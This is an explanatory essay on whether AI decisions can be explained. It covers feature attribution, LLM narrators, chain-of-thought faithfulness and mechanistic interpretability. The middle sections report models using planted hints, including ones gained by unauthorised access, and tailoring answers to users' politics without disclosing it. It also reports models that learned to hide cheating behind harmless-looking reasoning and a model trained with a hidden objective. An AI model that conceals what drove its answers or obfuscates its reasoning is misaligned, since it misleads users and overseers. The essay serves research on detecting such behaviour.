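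In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues worked out the scores algebraically for a simple problem of this kind and found that most of the methods they studied gave weight to the suppressor. Haufe and colleagues list LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations among such methods. Deletion tests don't reveal the problem, because removing x2 does make the predictions worse.

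SHAP's score for x2 is faithful to the model, since x2 appears in the formula with a coefficient of −1, but people often want to know more than which variables the formula contains. A regulator who sees a high score for race can't tell whether the model penalises a group or corrects for a bias in another variable. Counterfactual explanations have the same limitation. A lender may correctly tell an applicant that an income of £45,000 would have changed the model's decision, but this doesn't imply that a higher income would make the applicant more likely to repay.

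*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) says that the practical effect of suppressors is hard to estimate and likely to differ between fields. Haufe and colleagues describe newer methods that reject suppressors, under stated conditions, by examining how each variable relates to the target in the data. A bank can do this with its loan records, but it is much harder for a general chatbot, because the training data are vast and often secret, and there is no single target.

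### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger result about methods that, like SHAP, are "complete" and "linear". A method is complete if its scores sum to the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its average output over a set of comparison cases. It is linear if, when a model adds up a separate function of each variable, each variable's score depends only on its own function.

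A model that uses only income shows why this causes trouble. Suppose it gives an applicant on £30,000 a 60% chance of approval, against an average of 50%. Completeness forces the score for income to be +0.10. But the chance of approval could either rise or fall as income increases above £30,000. The score would be the same either way, so the applicant cannot learn from it whether earning more would help.

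The theorem extends this to many variables. Suppose someone uses a rule based only on the scores to decide which of two behaviours a model has near a given case, such as whether its output rises or falls with income. The rule's sensitivity is its chance of correctly detecting one behaviour, and its specificity is its chance of correctly detecting the other, each measured for the model where that chance is lowest. For any complete and linear scoring method, the two add up to at most 1, a total that a coin toss also achieves.

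The first main assumption is that the variable can take a continuous range of values around the case, and that some of the comparison cases lie outside the part of that range the person is asking about. The second is that the family of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the case with differently shaped behaviour further away. Neural networks of reasonable size generally satisfy the second assumption, but linear models don't, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly.

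The theorem concerns the least favourable models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested SHAP and other methods on ordinary ones, training ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used each method's scores to judge whether increasing a variable would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the variable at all. SHAP and a related method, Integrated Gradients, came close to random guessing. Simpler methods, including LIME, could do better on tabular data but were also close to guessing on images.

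More recent evidence from language models supports the same conclusion. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for 116 internal features with the effects of changing those features directly. The size of a score was modestly correlated with the size of the effect (0.26 to 0.28), but its direction was not reliably related to the direction of the effect.

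The theorem covers questions about how the output would change if a variable moved a little, so it does not make all attribution worthless. A statement that is either present or absent in a prompt doesn't have the range of values the theorem assumes. Bilodeau and colleagues also suggest testing the model directly. To learn whether a higher income would help, the bank can change the income and run the model again. To learn what the missed payments contributed in the full prompt, it can delete the statement about them and run the model once more. The probability of refusal falls from 0.80 to 0.40, which answers the question better than the Shapley score of 0.283.

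### Language models as narrators

Banks and hospitals still use many models that predict from tables, and attribution takes far less computation there. For models built from decision trees, the TreeSHAP algorithm calculates Shapley scores without trying every combination of inputs. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) describes SHAP as widely adopted in credit risk and money-laundering detection. Regulators expect firms in these fields to account for their decisions, and the spread of chatbots gives the firms no reason to stop using SHAP.

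It may even help them, because a language model can turn a list of scores into a written explanation. *Explingo* (2024), an early system of this kind, used one model to write the explanation and another to grade it. *NEURON* (2026) does something similar for clinical predictions. Its explanations mentioned factors that made up 94% of the total SHAP score, and they were rated 0.81 on criteria meant to reflect human needs, compared with 0.56 for the SHAP scores alone.

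Someone has to check that the letter matches the scores, and He and Martens (2026) automate this in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*. A language model extracts each variable's rank, direction of effect and value from the finished text. A simple program then compares them with the SHAP table and sends any errors back to the model that wrote the text. In one example about a school student, the first draft misstated how often the student went out, reversed the effect of weekend drinking and swapped the order of two variables. He and Martens tried five language models on five datasets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, cutting the number of unfaithful narratives by 90% in three rounds of correction.

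Without such a loop, accuracy depends on the model. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models explain unfavourable decisions about credit, jobs and education, using 100 cases from each of four datasets. Some explanations contained plausible but false statements. An applicant who believes one of these may try to change the wrong thing.

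Certain values in a person's record triggered the errors, and those values were more common in some social groups, so the errors affected those groups more. When the prompt disclosed a protected attribute such as sex or race, the models also gave some groups less explanation or described them more negatively. Using a more faithful model removed the differences in accuracy, and withholding the attribute removed most of the other differences. Both fixes are practical, but a bank would need to apply them together.

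All these tests measure whether the text agrees with the SHAP table, which He and Martens assume is faithful to the model. If the table contains a suppressor, even a perfectly accurate narrator will write a fluent but misleading sentence about the suppressor. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) warns that such narratives may work more as a reason to trust the AI than as help with a decision.

### Tracing an answer to its sources

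Attribution suits chatbots best when it scores documents. Many chatbots search for relevant pages and add them to the prompt before answering, and a reader who doubts a claim will want to know which page it came from. The chatbot can supply citations itself, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish a source that supports a claim from one that caused the model to make it. Readers can understand the question of what caused a claim, and researchers can check the answer. For example, if a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, no source supports the claim, but their method, ContextCite, can still find the sentence responsible because deleting it makes the claim less likely.

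Cohen-Wang and colleagues used the scores in three ways. A language model was much better at judging whether its statements were correct when they showed it only the passages that had caused those statements. Cutting a long context down to the most relevant passages improved the model's answers to questions. They also used the scores to find passages that an attacker had planted to control the answer.

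The method could have helped Ehsan find the source of the errors in ChatGPT's false summary, provided the paper's text was in the prompt. A high score for one sentence would suggest that the model had misread it. If no sentence scored highly, the invented authors probably came from the model's training data. However, ContextCite needs the probability of the original answer, which chatbot companies don't always reveal. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) offers a method for closed models. It reports that removing the sentences chosen by the method had a limited effect, because a model can often write something plausible from memory. A low score may therefore mean that the passage was irrelevant, or that the model could have produced the same information without it.

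*TokenShapley* (2025) calculates an exact score for each token, without sampling. To do this, it replaces the language model with a simpler one that looks up the most similar stored text. The scores are exact for the simpler model, but they explain the chatbot only as far as the two models behave alike.

When a model answers from memory, researchers may want to know which training documents produced the answer. In principle, they can use the same arithmetic, with training examples in place of statements. Butler and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. They found groups of training images whose combined effect on a classification was larger than the sum of their separate effects, and near-duplicates whose combined effect was smaller. This would be much harder to do for a chatbot, because testing the effect of deleting a document from the training data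 means training the model again, whereas deleting a sentence from a prompt takes only one more run. Researchers therefore have to estimate the effect of a document and can rarely check the estimate directly.

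## Whether a model's own account of its reasoning explains its answer

Attribution methods can need hundreds of runs of a model, and someone still has to interpret the scores they return. Asking a chatbot why it gave an answer takes one more message, and the user gets a reply in ordinary language and can ask follow-up questions. The reply can also have the features that Miller found people expect of an explanation. If so, XAI seems superfluous, because the model already explains itself.

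This argument assumes that the reply is faithful, meaning that the reasons it gives are the ones that led to the answer. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (Pafla, Larson and colleagues, 2026) uses an imaginary clinic to show how hard this can be to check. The clinic must decide which patients with chest pain should see a cardiologist the same day. Under a simple rule, a patient needs two points to be seen that day. An abnormal heart trace counts one point, a raised level of the protein troponin counts another, and being over 65 counts half a point, while an obvious cause outside the heart subtracts one. An older patient with an abnormal trace has 1.5 points, and a raised troponin result takes the total to 2.5, so staff can see what changed the decision. When a doctor asks a chatbot what would happen if only the troponin result changed, it replies that this depends on the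 overall picture. That sounds sensible but gives the doctor no prediction to test.

### What users see

A model's chain of thought is the text it writes before its final answer. Developers train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought because this improves their answers to hard problems. The model uses this text as input when it generates the answer, so the text can affect the answer.

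Users of the best-known chatbots rarely see the raw chain of thought. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show a summary instead. A summary can leave out the revealing parts of the original. When a user asks "why?" after the answer, the chatbot writes a justification, which cannot have influenced the earlier answer.

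A model can mention a cause of its answer in its chain of thought but omit it from its final answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) studied 12 open-weight reasoning models. When a hint in the prompt had changed a model's answer, a keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A keyword search is crude because it also counts cases where a model mentions the hint only to reject it, but this method alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

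### Sarkar's "exoplanations"

Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that the reasons a chatbot gives for an answer are not an explanation of it. An explanation of the mechanism would draw on the training data, parameters or internal activity behind the answer. If the model has no access to these while it writes the justification, the justification cannot reflect them. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they stand outside the process they seem to describe, and thinks the same is true when a single prompt asks for both the answer and the reasons.

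As an example of the harm, Sarkar cites the New York lawyers who filed a brief containing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to verify one by asking ChatGPT, which replied that the case was real and that legal databases contained it. The incident shows the danger of relying on a model's assurances, but the lawyers had asked whether a case existed, not how ChatGPT had produced it.

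The argument depends on a condition that may not hold. When a language model writes a new token, it can draw on stored internal activity from earlier tokens as well as the words themselves. Some trace of how the model reached its answer may therefore be available when it writes the justification, though only experiments can show whether models use that trace. The argument is also weaker for a chain of thought, which comes before the answer and may help produce it.

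### Planting a hint

Researchers usually test faithfulness by introducing a cause they know about. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, then ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its account mentions the hint.

Suppose they do this with 100 four-option questions. The model keeps its answer on 62, switches to the hinted option on 30 and switches to one of the other two options on 8. The faithfulness rate counts only the 30 switches to the hinted option. If the chain of thought mentions the professor in 12 of them, the rate is 12/30, or 40%. But models also change their answers by chance. The 8 other switches average 4 per option, so about 4 of the 30 would probably have happened without the hint. Excluding those 4 gives 12/26, or 46%.

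*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) recounts the early results. In 2023, Turpin and co-workers wrote prompts whose example questions always had the correct option in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. Their chains of thought justified the wrong answers in detail and never mentioned the ordering.

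Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut a model's chain of thought short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it, then checked whether the answer changed. If it didn't, the model had probably not relied on the chain of thought. Claude models relied on it much more for some tasks than for others.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the hint test to reasoning models, using six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Young notes that the unfaithful chains of thought in that study were longer than the faithful ones, so length is not a sign of faithfulness. Reasoning models still did better than ordinary ones. Chua and Evans, in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), found that R1 mentioned one kind of cue in 59% of the answers it had changed, compared with 7% for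 Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But R1's rate was much lower for other cues, and 0% for one of them.

### Results from newer models

The 12 models Young tested changed their answers to match a hint in 10,276 cases. According to Claude Sonnet 4, which served as the judge, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of them, or 69.7%. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had almost no relation to model size. R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly double its rate in Anthropic's study. Young's hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, which may account for part of the difference.

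The judge may account for more of it. Young also classified the cases with a keyword search, then used a panel of three language models where the search found nothing. This method gave an overall rate of 82.6% and changed which hints looked most likely to go unmentioned.

| Content of the hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
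| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automated grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer obtained by unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Young concludes from the first set of figures that models are least open about social pressure. In the second set, they are most open about the professor's opinion. Nearly every affected chain of thought apparently mentioned the professor, but Claude Sonnet 4 counted a mention only if the reasoning seemed to depend on it. Young's conclusion therefore depends largely on one model's judgment of what other models relied on.

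Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and several versions of GPT-5.6. Anthropic had written in its reports on recent models that hint tests no longer worked, because the models had largely stopped following hints. Redwood found that all thirty models still followed hints, though less often when the hint was wrong. Like Young, it could not reproduce Anthropic's low figure for R1 with a recent model as judge. With the older Claude 3 Opus as judge, its result was close to the published one. No one has ground truth to show which judge is right.

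All thirty models were less likely to acknowledge correct hints than wrong ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Some of that gap was an artefact, because the researchers gave correct hints only on questions that a model had first got wrong, and models sometimes get such questions right on a second attempt without help. Removing the questions that models got right in this way reduced the gap to 19 points. The remaining gap is a problem for users, because a convincing derivation of a correct answer may hide that the model got the answer from the prompt.

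The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints comparatively often and rarely mentioned them. But Redwood could see only summaries of the reasoning from these models and the newest Claude models, so the raw text may have mentioned hints that the summaries left out.

*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) examines the influence of the user's own leanings, which is more realistic than that of an answer planted in an exam question. In one scenario, the user asks about a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the prompt also reveals whether the user is liberal or conservative. This information comes either in the user's message or through a tool, such as an email lookup. It is either a plain summary or raw material from which the model has to infer the preference.

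Across 15 open-weight models, between 43% and 58% of answers followed the user's preference, depending on how the model received it. Gema and colleagues then checked whether the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer. For every model, it did so less often when the information came through a tool or when the model had to infer the preference. If half of all answers follow the preference and the chain of thought records the decision in 40% of those, then 30% of all answers are tailored with no record of it. Telling the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the difference between tools and messages in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the difference narrowed mainly because unrecorded tailoring became more common for messages. Assistants that can read a user's files are becoming common, so these results may matter more to ordinary users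 than the results on exam questions.

### Whether leaving something out is unfaithful

Barez and colleagues set three conditions for a faithful chain of thought. Its reasoning must be sound, its steps must affect the answer, and it must disclose the relevant causes. Leaving out a hint that influenced the answer violates the last condition, and Barez and colleagues give examples that violate the others. In one, a model calculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in the next step without comment. In another, researchers who traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku found that it added 36 and 59 partly by matching them to a remembered pattern for numbers of about that size. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

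They think the cause may be that a language model does many computations in parallel, while a text is a single sequence of steps and can describe only some of them. Yet they estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought treated it as a way to interpret models, including 16 of 42 on medicine. They recommend that people keep using chains of thought to communicate, but not treat them as sufficient explanations unless other tests confirm them.

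Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that an account can be incomplete without being unfaithful, since any short explanation leaves things out. They ran the hint test on three small models, and it classed at least 80% of the affected chains of thought as unfaithful. They then ran other tests on the same chains of thought, such as replacing the whole chain with three dots to see whether the answer changed. For some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test passed at least one other test.

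They also sampled each response many times. If a model leaves out the hint only to be brief, some of the samples should mention it. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 samples from Google's Gemma model mentioned it was close to 90%. When the hint was in metadata or marked by black squares, extra samples made little difference in the small models. This suggests that brevity explains the omission of the professor's opinion but not of the other hints. However, a user normally sees only one response and has no reason to request more.

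Their most interesting test separates two routes by which a hint can act. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer when the model gets question x and chain of thought c. Let xₕ be the question with the hint, and cₕ the chain of thought the model wrote after seeing it. Then

direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c),

indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c).

Suppose p(x, c) is 0.10. If adding the hint but keeping the original text raises it to 0.30, the direct effect is 0.20. If leaving out the hint but using the text generated with it raises it to 0.50, the indirect effect is 0.40, and most of the influence passes through the text. When the hint was the professor's opinion, Zaman and Srivastava found a clear indirect effect in all three small models, even where the text didn't mention the professor. So these chains of thought influenced the answers rather than just following a decision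 already made. The model they used to detect mentions of hints was unreliable, with a precision of only 36%, but two of their other tests gave the same results on texts that contained no hint words.

*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) points out that no test can serve as the standard for the others while the model's real reasoning is unknown. But the practical dispute can be settled without such a standard. Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving out a hint does not make the rest of the text false, but for the refused loan applicant, the omission may be what matters. If the applicant's postcode led the model to write harsher reasoning about their income, that reasoning helped cause the refusal, but a letter that repeated it without mentioning the postcode would still mislead them.

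### When a model has to work in writing

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives a different reply. A model can use a hint such as "the answer is A" without writing anything down, so there is little reason to expect its text to mention the hint. If it can use a hint only by working through several steps, those steps should appear in what it writes, because it needs the text to work them out.

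METR tested this by giving models maths problems they had failed in all ten attempts, along with clues that gave away the answer. A correct answer therefore meant that the model had used the clue. The 131 clues ranged from plain statements to puzzles hidden in emails. METR measured a clue's difficulty by estimating how likely the model was to solve it without writing anything first. By this measure, the three clues taken from Anthropic's study were trivial for every model tested. METR then examined 21,272 runs in which the model needed the chain of thought to use the clue, and found only three in which the chain of thought was plausibly unfaithful.

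This result uses a relaxed definition of faithfulness, under which the text passes if it either mentions the clue or shows every major step in working it out. In METR's example, a model works out the sum in a clue correctly but attributes the numbers to a dream. An engineer could use that text to look for signs of cheating, but it gives a false account of where the answer came from.

METR also had OpenAI's o3 read the chains of thought, without seeing the clues, and judge whether a model had used one. It flagged 99.3% of the runs that had used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that hadn't. Even at this accuracy, most alarms would be false if clue use were rare. If one run in a thousand used a clue, 100,000 runs would give about 99 correct alarms and 3,800 false ones.

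Detection was much harder in the experiment by Gema and colleagues, in which GPT-5.6-Luna read the whole exchange and scored how far the answer had been adapted to the user. It scored a tailored answer higher than an untailored one only 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The two results are compatible because a model needs written steps to decipher a puzzle, but can lean towards a user's politics or mark down an applicant because of a postcode without them.

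The range of tasks for which models need to write out their reasoning may also be shrinking. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that many frontier models did arithmetic more accurately when they processed meaningless filler tokens before answering, which shows they can use extra computation without putting it into words.

### Training models to report on themselves

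Developers mostly train language models to give good answers, so poor self-explanations may reflect a lack of training more than a lack of ability. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) tested this on classification tasks. The researchers built one-word explanations that were likely to be faithful to each model's own predictions, then trained the models on them. Faithfulness scores for models with 13 billion parameters rose by 0.115, 0.094 and 0.292 for three styles of explanation. Training on the correct answers to the same tasks often raised the scores by less than 0.01 or lowered them, so the gain came from the explanations rather than from extra practice at the tasks. However, explaining a classification in one word is much simpler than explaining a paragraph of advice.

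Zaman and Srivastava warn against rewarding models for mentioning artificial hints, since a model could learn to do that without disclosing more of the real influences on its answers. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) applies a stricter test by examining whether a model can learn to describe its own internal workings better than explanation methods learned from other models can. If an outside model did equally well, the first model's account would be a prediction that anyone with the right data could make, and that model would have no special access to itself.

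Introspection experiments test directly whether a model has access to its own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers added a pattern of internal activity associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, to the activity of Claude Opus 4.1. They told the model that someone might have injected a "thought" and asked whether it noticed one. On control trials they injected nothing. The model sometimes detected the injection and named the concept. It did so immediately, before its own output could have revealed the concept.

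*Latent Introspection* (2026) found similar signals in open-weight models, but they were sensitive to the prompt. Llama-3.3-70B was 75.2% accurate without background information and 37.9% accurate after reading a document about introspection, although the same document helped a smaller Qwen model. Critics think the effect may have a simpler cause, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Lederman and Mahowald investigated whether a model reports an anomaly only because the injection makes the text in front of it seem unusual. The same paper reports that Rivera and Africa used a small amount of extra training to let models detect up to 95.5% of injections and name 71.2% of the concepts, including ones absent from the training, with no false alarms.

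These results count against Sarkar's strongest claim, because a model that can name a planted concept has some access to its own internal activity. They are much weaker evidence about ordinary explanations, because noticing one strong, artificial signal when asked about it is easier than identifying which of many normal influences led to a particular sentence.

### What a self-explanation can be used for

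A reader can often check the reasons a model gives without knowing whether they produced its answer. If a chatbot writes a spreadsheet formula and explains what each part does, the user can test the formula. A proof's validity does not depend on how the model found it. Sarkar recommends using self-explanations this way, with a warning that they do not describe how the model works, and suggests that chatbots offer arguments for and against their answers. The warning matters because a one-sided justification can make people more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it is right.

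When someone needs to know what caused an answer, a self-explanation can suggest what to test. If the bank's model gives low income as its reason, the bank can raise the income in the prompt and run the model again, several times if its answers vary. The doctor in the imaginary clinic could do the same with the troponin result. The bank should also change details that the model did not mention, such as the postcode, because models in the hint tests often left out something that had changed their answer.

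Developers can check a model's raw chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. If a model writes that it will copy the answer from leaked grading code, they have good reason to investigate. The absence of such a passage is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, especially if the model could have misbehaved without working anything out in writing. Developers can also ruin this check by penalising models for suspicious reasoning during training. Barez and colleagues cite work by Baker and co-workers in which models trained this way learned to write harmless-looking text while continuing to cheat.

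## Whether looking inside the model yields an explanation

Self-explanations can leave out what caused an answer, and attribution scores relate the answer only to the prompt. Someone who can inspect the network may be able to trace the computation that produced the answer. Ehsan and Riedl doubt that this can help most people, because outsiders have no access to the networks behind chatbots, and even if someone looked inside one, "we will not understand what we see".

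### Who can look inside

A model's weights, or parameters, stay the same once training ends. Its activations are the values its neurons take while it processes a particular text. Ehsan and Riedl wrote that outsiders could inspect neither the weights nor the activations of ChatGPT, GPT-4, Microsoft Copilot, Gemini, Claude or Meta AI. This was too broad even in 2024, because Meta had published the weights of the Llama models that Meta AI ran on. Open models have since become much larger. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata (2026) of Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, reports studying the neurons of models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

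Outsiders can't tell how far findings on open models apply to closed ones. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters regrets this but expects at least some of the methods to work on closed models too.

The developers of closed models can inspect them, and an exercise at Anthropic suggests this helps. Researchers there trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model text and read its replies, failed. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), notes that some of the successful teams made good use of interpretability tools. The training data may have helped them as much as the weights did.

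People who use a model only through an interface have gained no access to its internals. But a refused loan applicant in 2016 couldn't inspect the bank's classifier either, and depended on the bank to explain it. It matters more whether someone with a reason to explain the decision has access. A bank has that access if it runs an open-weight model on its own computers, but not if it rents a closed chatbot. Ehsan and Riedl suggest a partial workaround for systems built from several modules. If a chatbot searches the web before it answers, people can examine the documents that the search passes to the language model, even though the model is closed.

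### From neurons to features

Ehsan and Riedl are right that the raw numbers mean nothing to most people. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to translate them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the goal as reverse engineering a network into concepts and algorithms that people can understand.

Researchers began by studying single neurons. In early image models, some neurons responded to recognisable things such as cars or wheels, but most neurons in language models seemed to respond to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents concepts as combinations of neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* introduces the idea for lay readers. A network with 1,000 neurons could represent at most 1,000 concepts if each neuron stood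 for one. Using combinations makes room for many more, but each neuron then takes part in several concepts.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. They run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activations at one point in the network, which gives a list of numbers x for each token. The autoencoder converts x into a much longer list f, then tries to rebuild x from f:

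f = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Df + c.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the autoencoder learns W, b, D and c. Training makes the following sum as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term is the error in rebuilding x. The second penalizes the entries of f, which pushes most of them to zero for any given token, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each entry of f is called a feature. The matching column of D, usually fixed at length 1, is the pattern of activity that the feature stands for.

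Suppose two neurons in a bank's model have activations of 3 and 4, and the autoencoder has learned three features. "Missed payments" is the pattern (1, 0), "no regular income" is (0, 1) and "bankruptcy" is (0.6, 0.8). The activations could mean missed payments at strength 3 and no regular income at strength 4, or bankruptcy alone at strength 5, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). Both readings reproduce the activations exactly, but the penalty is 7λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so training favours the second. If the model was representing missed payments and no regular income, the autoencoder's reading is wrong.

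To label a feature, researchers read the passages that activate it most strongly, or have a language model read them. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the company found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. One responded to hedging or hesitating, and another to genres of music that express discontent. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so 30 million would be at most 3% of them.

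Autoencoders also lose information. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that when activations rebuilt by the best autoencoders of the time replaced the originals at a single layer, the language model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Following a computation through several layers requires several autoencoders, which can lose even more information. An explanation based only on the features may therefore omit information the model relies on.

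### Tracing a two-step answer

A list of active features does not show how one leads to another. A circuit is a group of connected features that carries out a task. In Anthropic's best-known example, from 2025, Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas and correctly answers Austin. Anthropic's researchers wanted to know whether the model first identifies Texas or has memorised a link between the two cities.

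They first trained a set of features to stand in for part of the network, reproducing its layers' outputs from their inputs. They ran the prompt and noted which features were active. Next they calculated how much each active feature contributed to each later one by multiplying its activation by the strength of the connection between them. For example, if a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 2, and each unit of activation adds 0.6 to the input of a "Texas" feature, the contribution is 1.2.

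An attribution graph displays the results. Its nodes represent the words of the prompt, the active features, the possible answers and activity that the features fail to capture. Its arrows represent the contributions between nodes. The researchers removed the least important nodes and arrows, then grouped similar features by hand. In the finished graph, "Dallas" led to "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together led to "Austin". "Dallas" also linked directly to "Austin", so the model seems to have both worked out the answer and remembered it.

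The graph describes the stand-in features, so it is only a hypothesis about the original network. The researchers tested it by intervening in the original. When they suppressed the "Texas" features, the model became less likely to answer Austin. When they replaced them with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, it answered Sacramento. A model that had only memorised the link between Dallas and Austin would not be expected to change its answer to Sacramento.

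This result counts against the claim that explaining large language models is impossible. The explanation is short enough for anyone to follow, and it correctly predicted how the answer would change. But the result doesn't show how often such explanations are available. Anthropic's researchers reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged the insight themselves, so the rate for ordinary conversations could be quite different. Even the successful graphs captured only part of the computation, and prompts of a few dozen words took people hours to analyze. Each graph also explains only one token of output, whereas the false summary ChatGPT gave Ehsan contained hundreds.

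### Explanations of untrained networks

In a neuroscience study, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analyses of the time found regions of its brain that seemed to predict social emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) warns of the same problem in research on neural networks. Feature attribution, sparse autoencoders and even causal tests can all produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random. So can probing, in which researchers train a simple classifier to read some property from a model's activations.

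Such errors come partly from making many comparisons. If an analyst tests 10,000 points in a brain and accepts any result that chance would produce one time in 1,000, about ten points will look meaningful even in a dead fish. Testing every feature of an autoencoder with a million features would produce about a hundred times as many chance results at the same threshold.

Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and to test it against a specific alternative. They also ask whether the evidence could single out one explanation. In the example of the two neurons it can't, because bankruptcy fits the activations exactly as well as missed payments combined with no regular income.

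The Dallas experiment stands up fairly well to this criticism. The researchers' explanation had a clear alternative, that the model had memorised the answer, and the two hypotheses made different predictions. The researchers are also unlikely to have got an answer as specific as "Sacramento" by luck. The criticism applies much more strongly to features that researchers have labelled from a few striking passages and never tested.

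### Whether the effort is worthwhile

In April 2025, Amodei argued that developers urgently need to look inside their models. A model that has learned to deceive people may behave well whenever they test it, so its behaviour is poor evidence about its aims. Amodei's long-term hope is a kind of brain scan for AI that would reveal deception, power-seeking and weaknesses that let users get around a model's safeguards. Amodei expected the scan to be reliable within five to ten years, but thought that AI as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive before then, in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

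Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued in May 2025 that trying to explain a model by studying its individual parts is misguided. They compare neural networks to other complex systems, noting that meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following single molecules and psychologists don't study people one brain cell at a time. They doubt that anyone can compress a terabyte-sized model into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp, and they point to a decade of work with few practical results. They recommend studying patterns spread across the whole network, which researchers can identify and adjust without knowing what each part does.

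The objection is strongest against the hope of understanding a whole model. It is weaker against explanations of single answers, since the model takes only a few steps from "Dallas" to "Austin" however large it is. Some complex systems also have parts worth studying on their own. Doctors can trace some diseases to one faulty protein, even though they can't predict a patient's life from their cells.

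Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a middle position after disappointing experiments. In March 2025 it reported using sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. When the prompts differed from the training data, detectors built on the autoencoders' features did worse than a linear probe, a simple formula trained directly on the model's activations. The team gave autoencoders a lower priority. In December 2025 it set out a "pragmatic" approach, in which researchers start from a concrete safety problem, try the simplest method first and measure progress on a task with a clear result.

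DeepMind's finding is evidence against the idea that understanding a model's parts is the best way to catch its faults. It is less relevant to explanation, because detecting a fault and explaining it are different tasks. For example, a linear probe can classify a prompt as probably harmful without showing why.

### Cammarata's case for readable neurons

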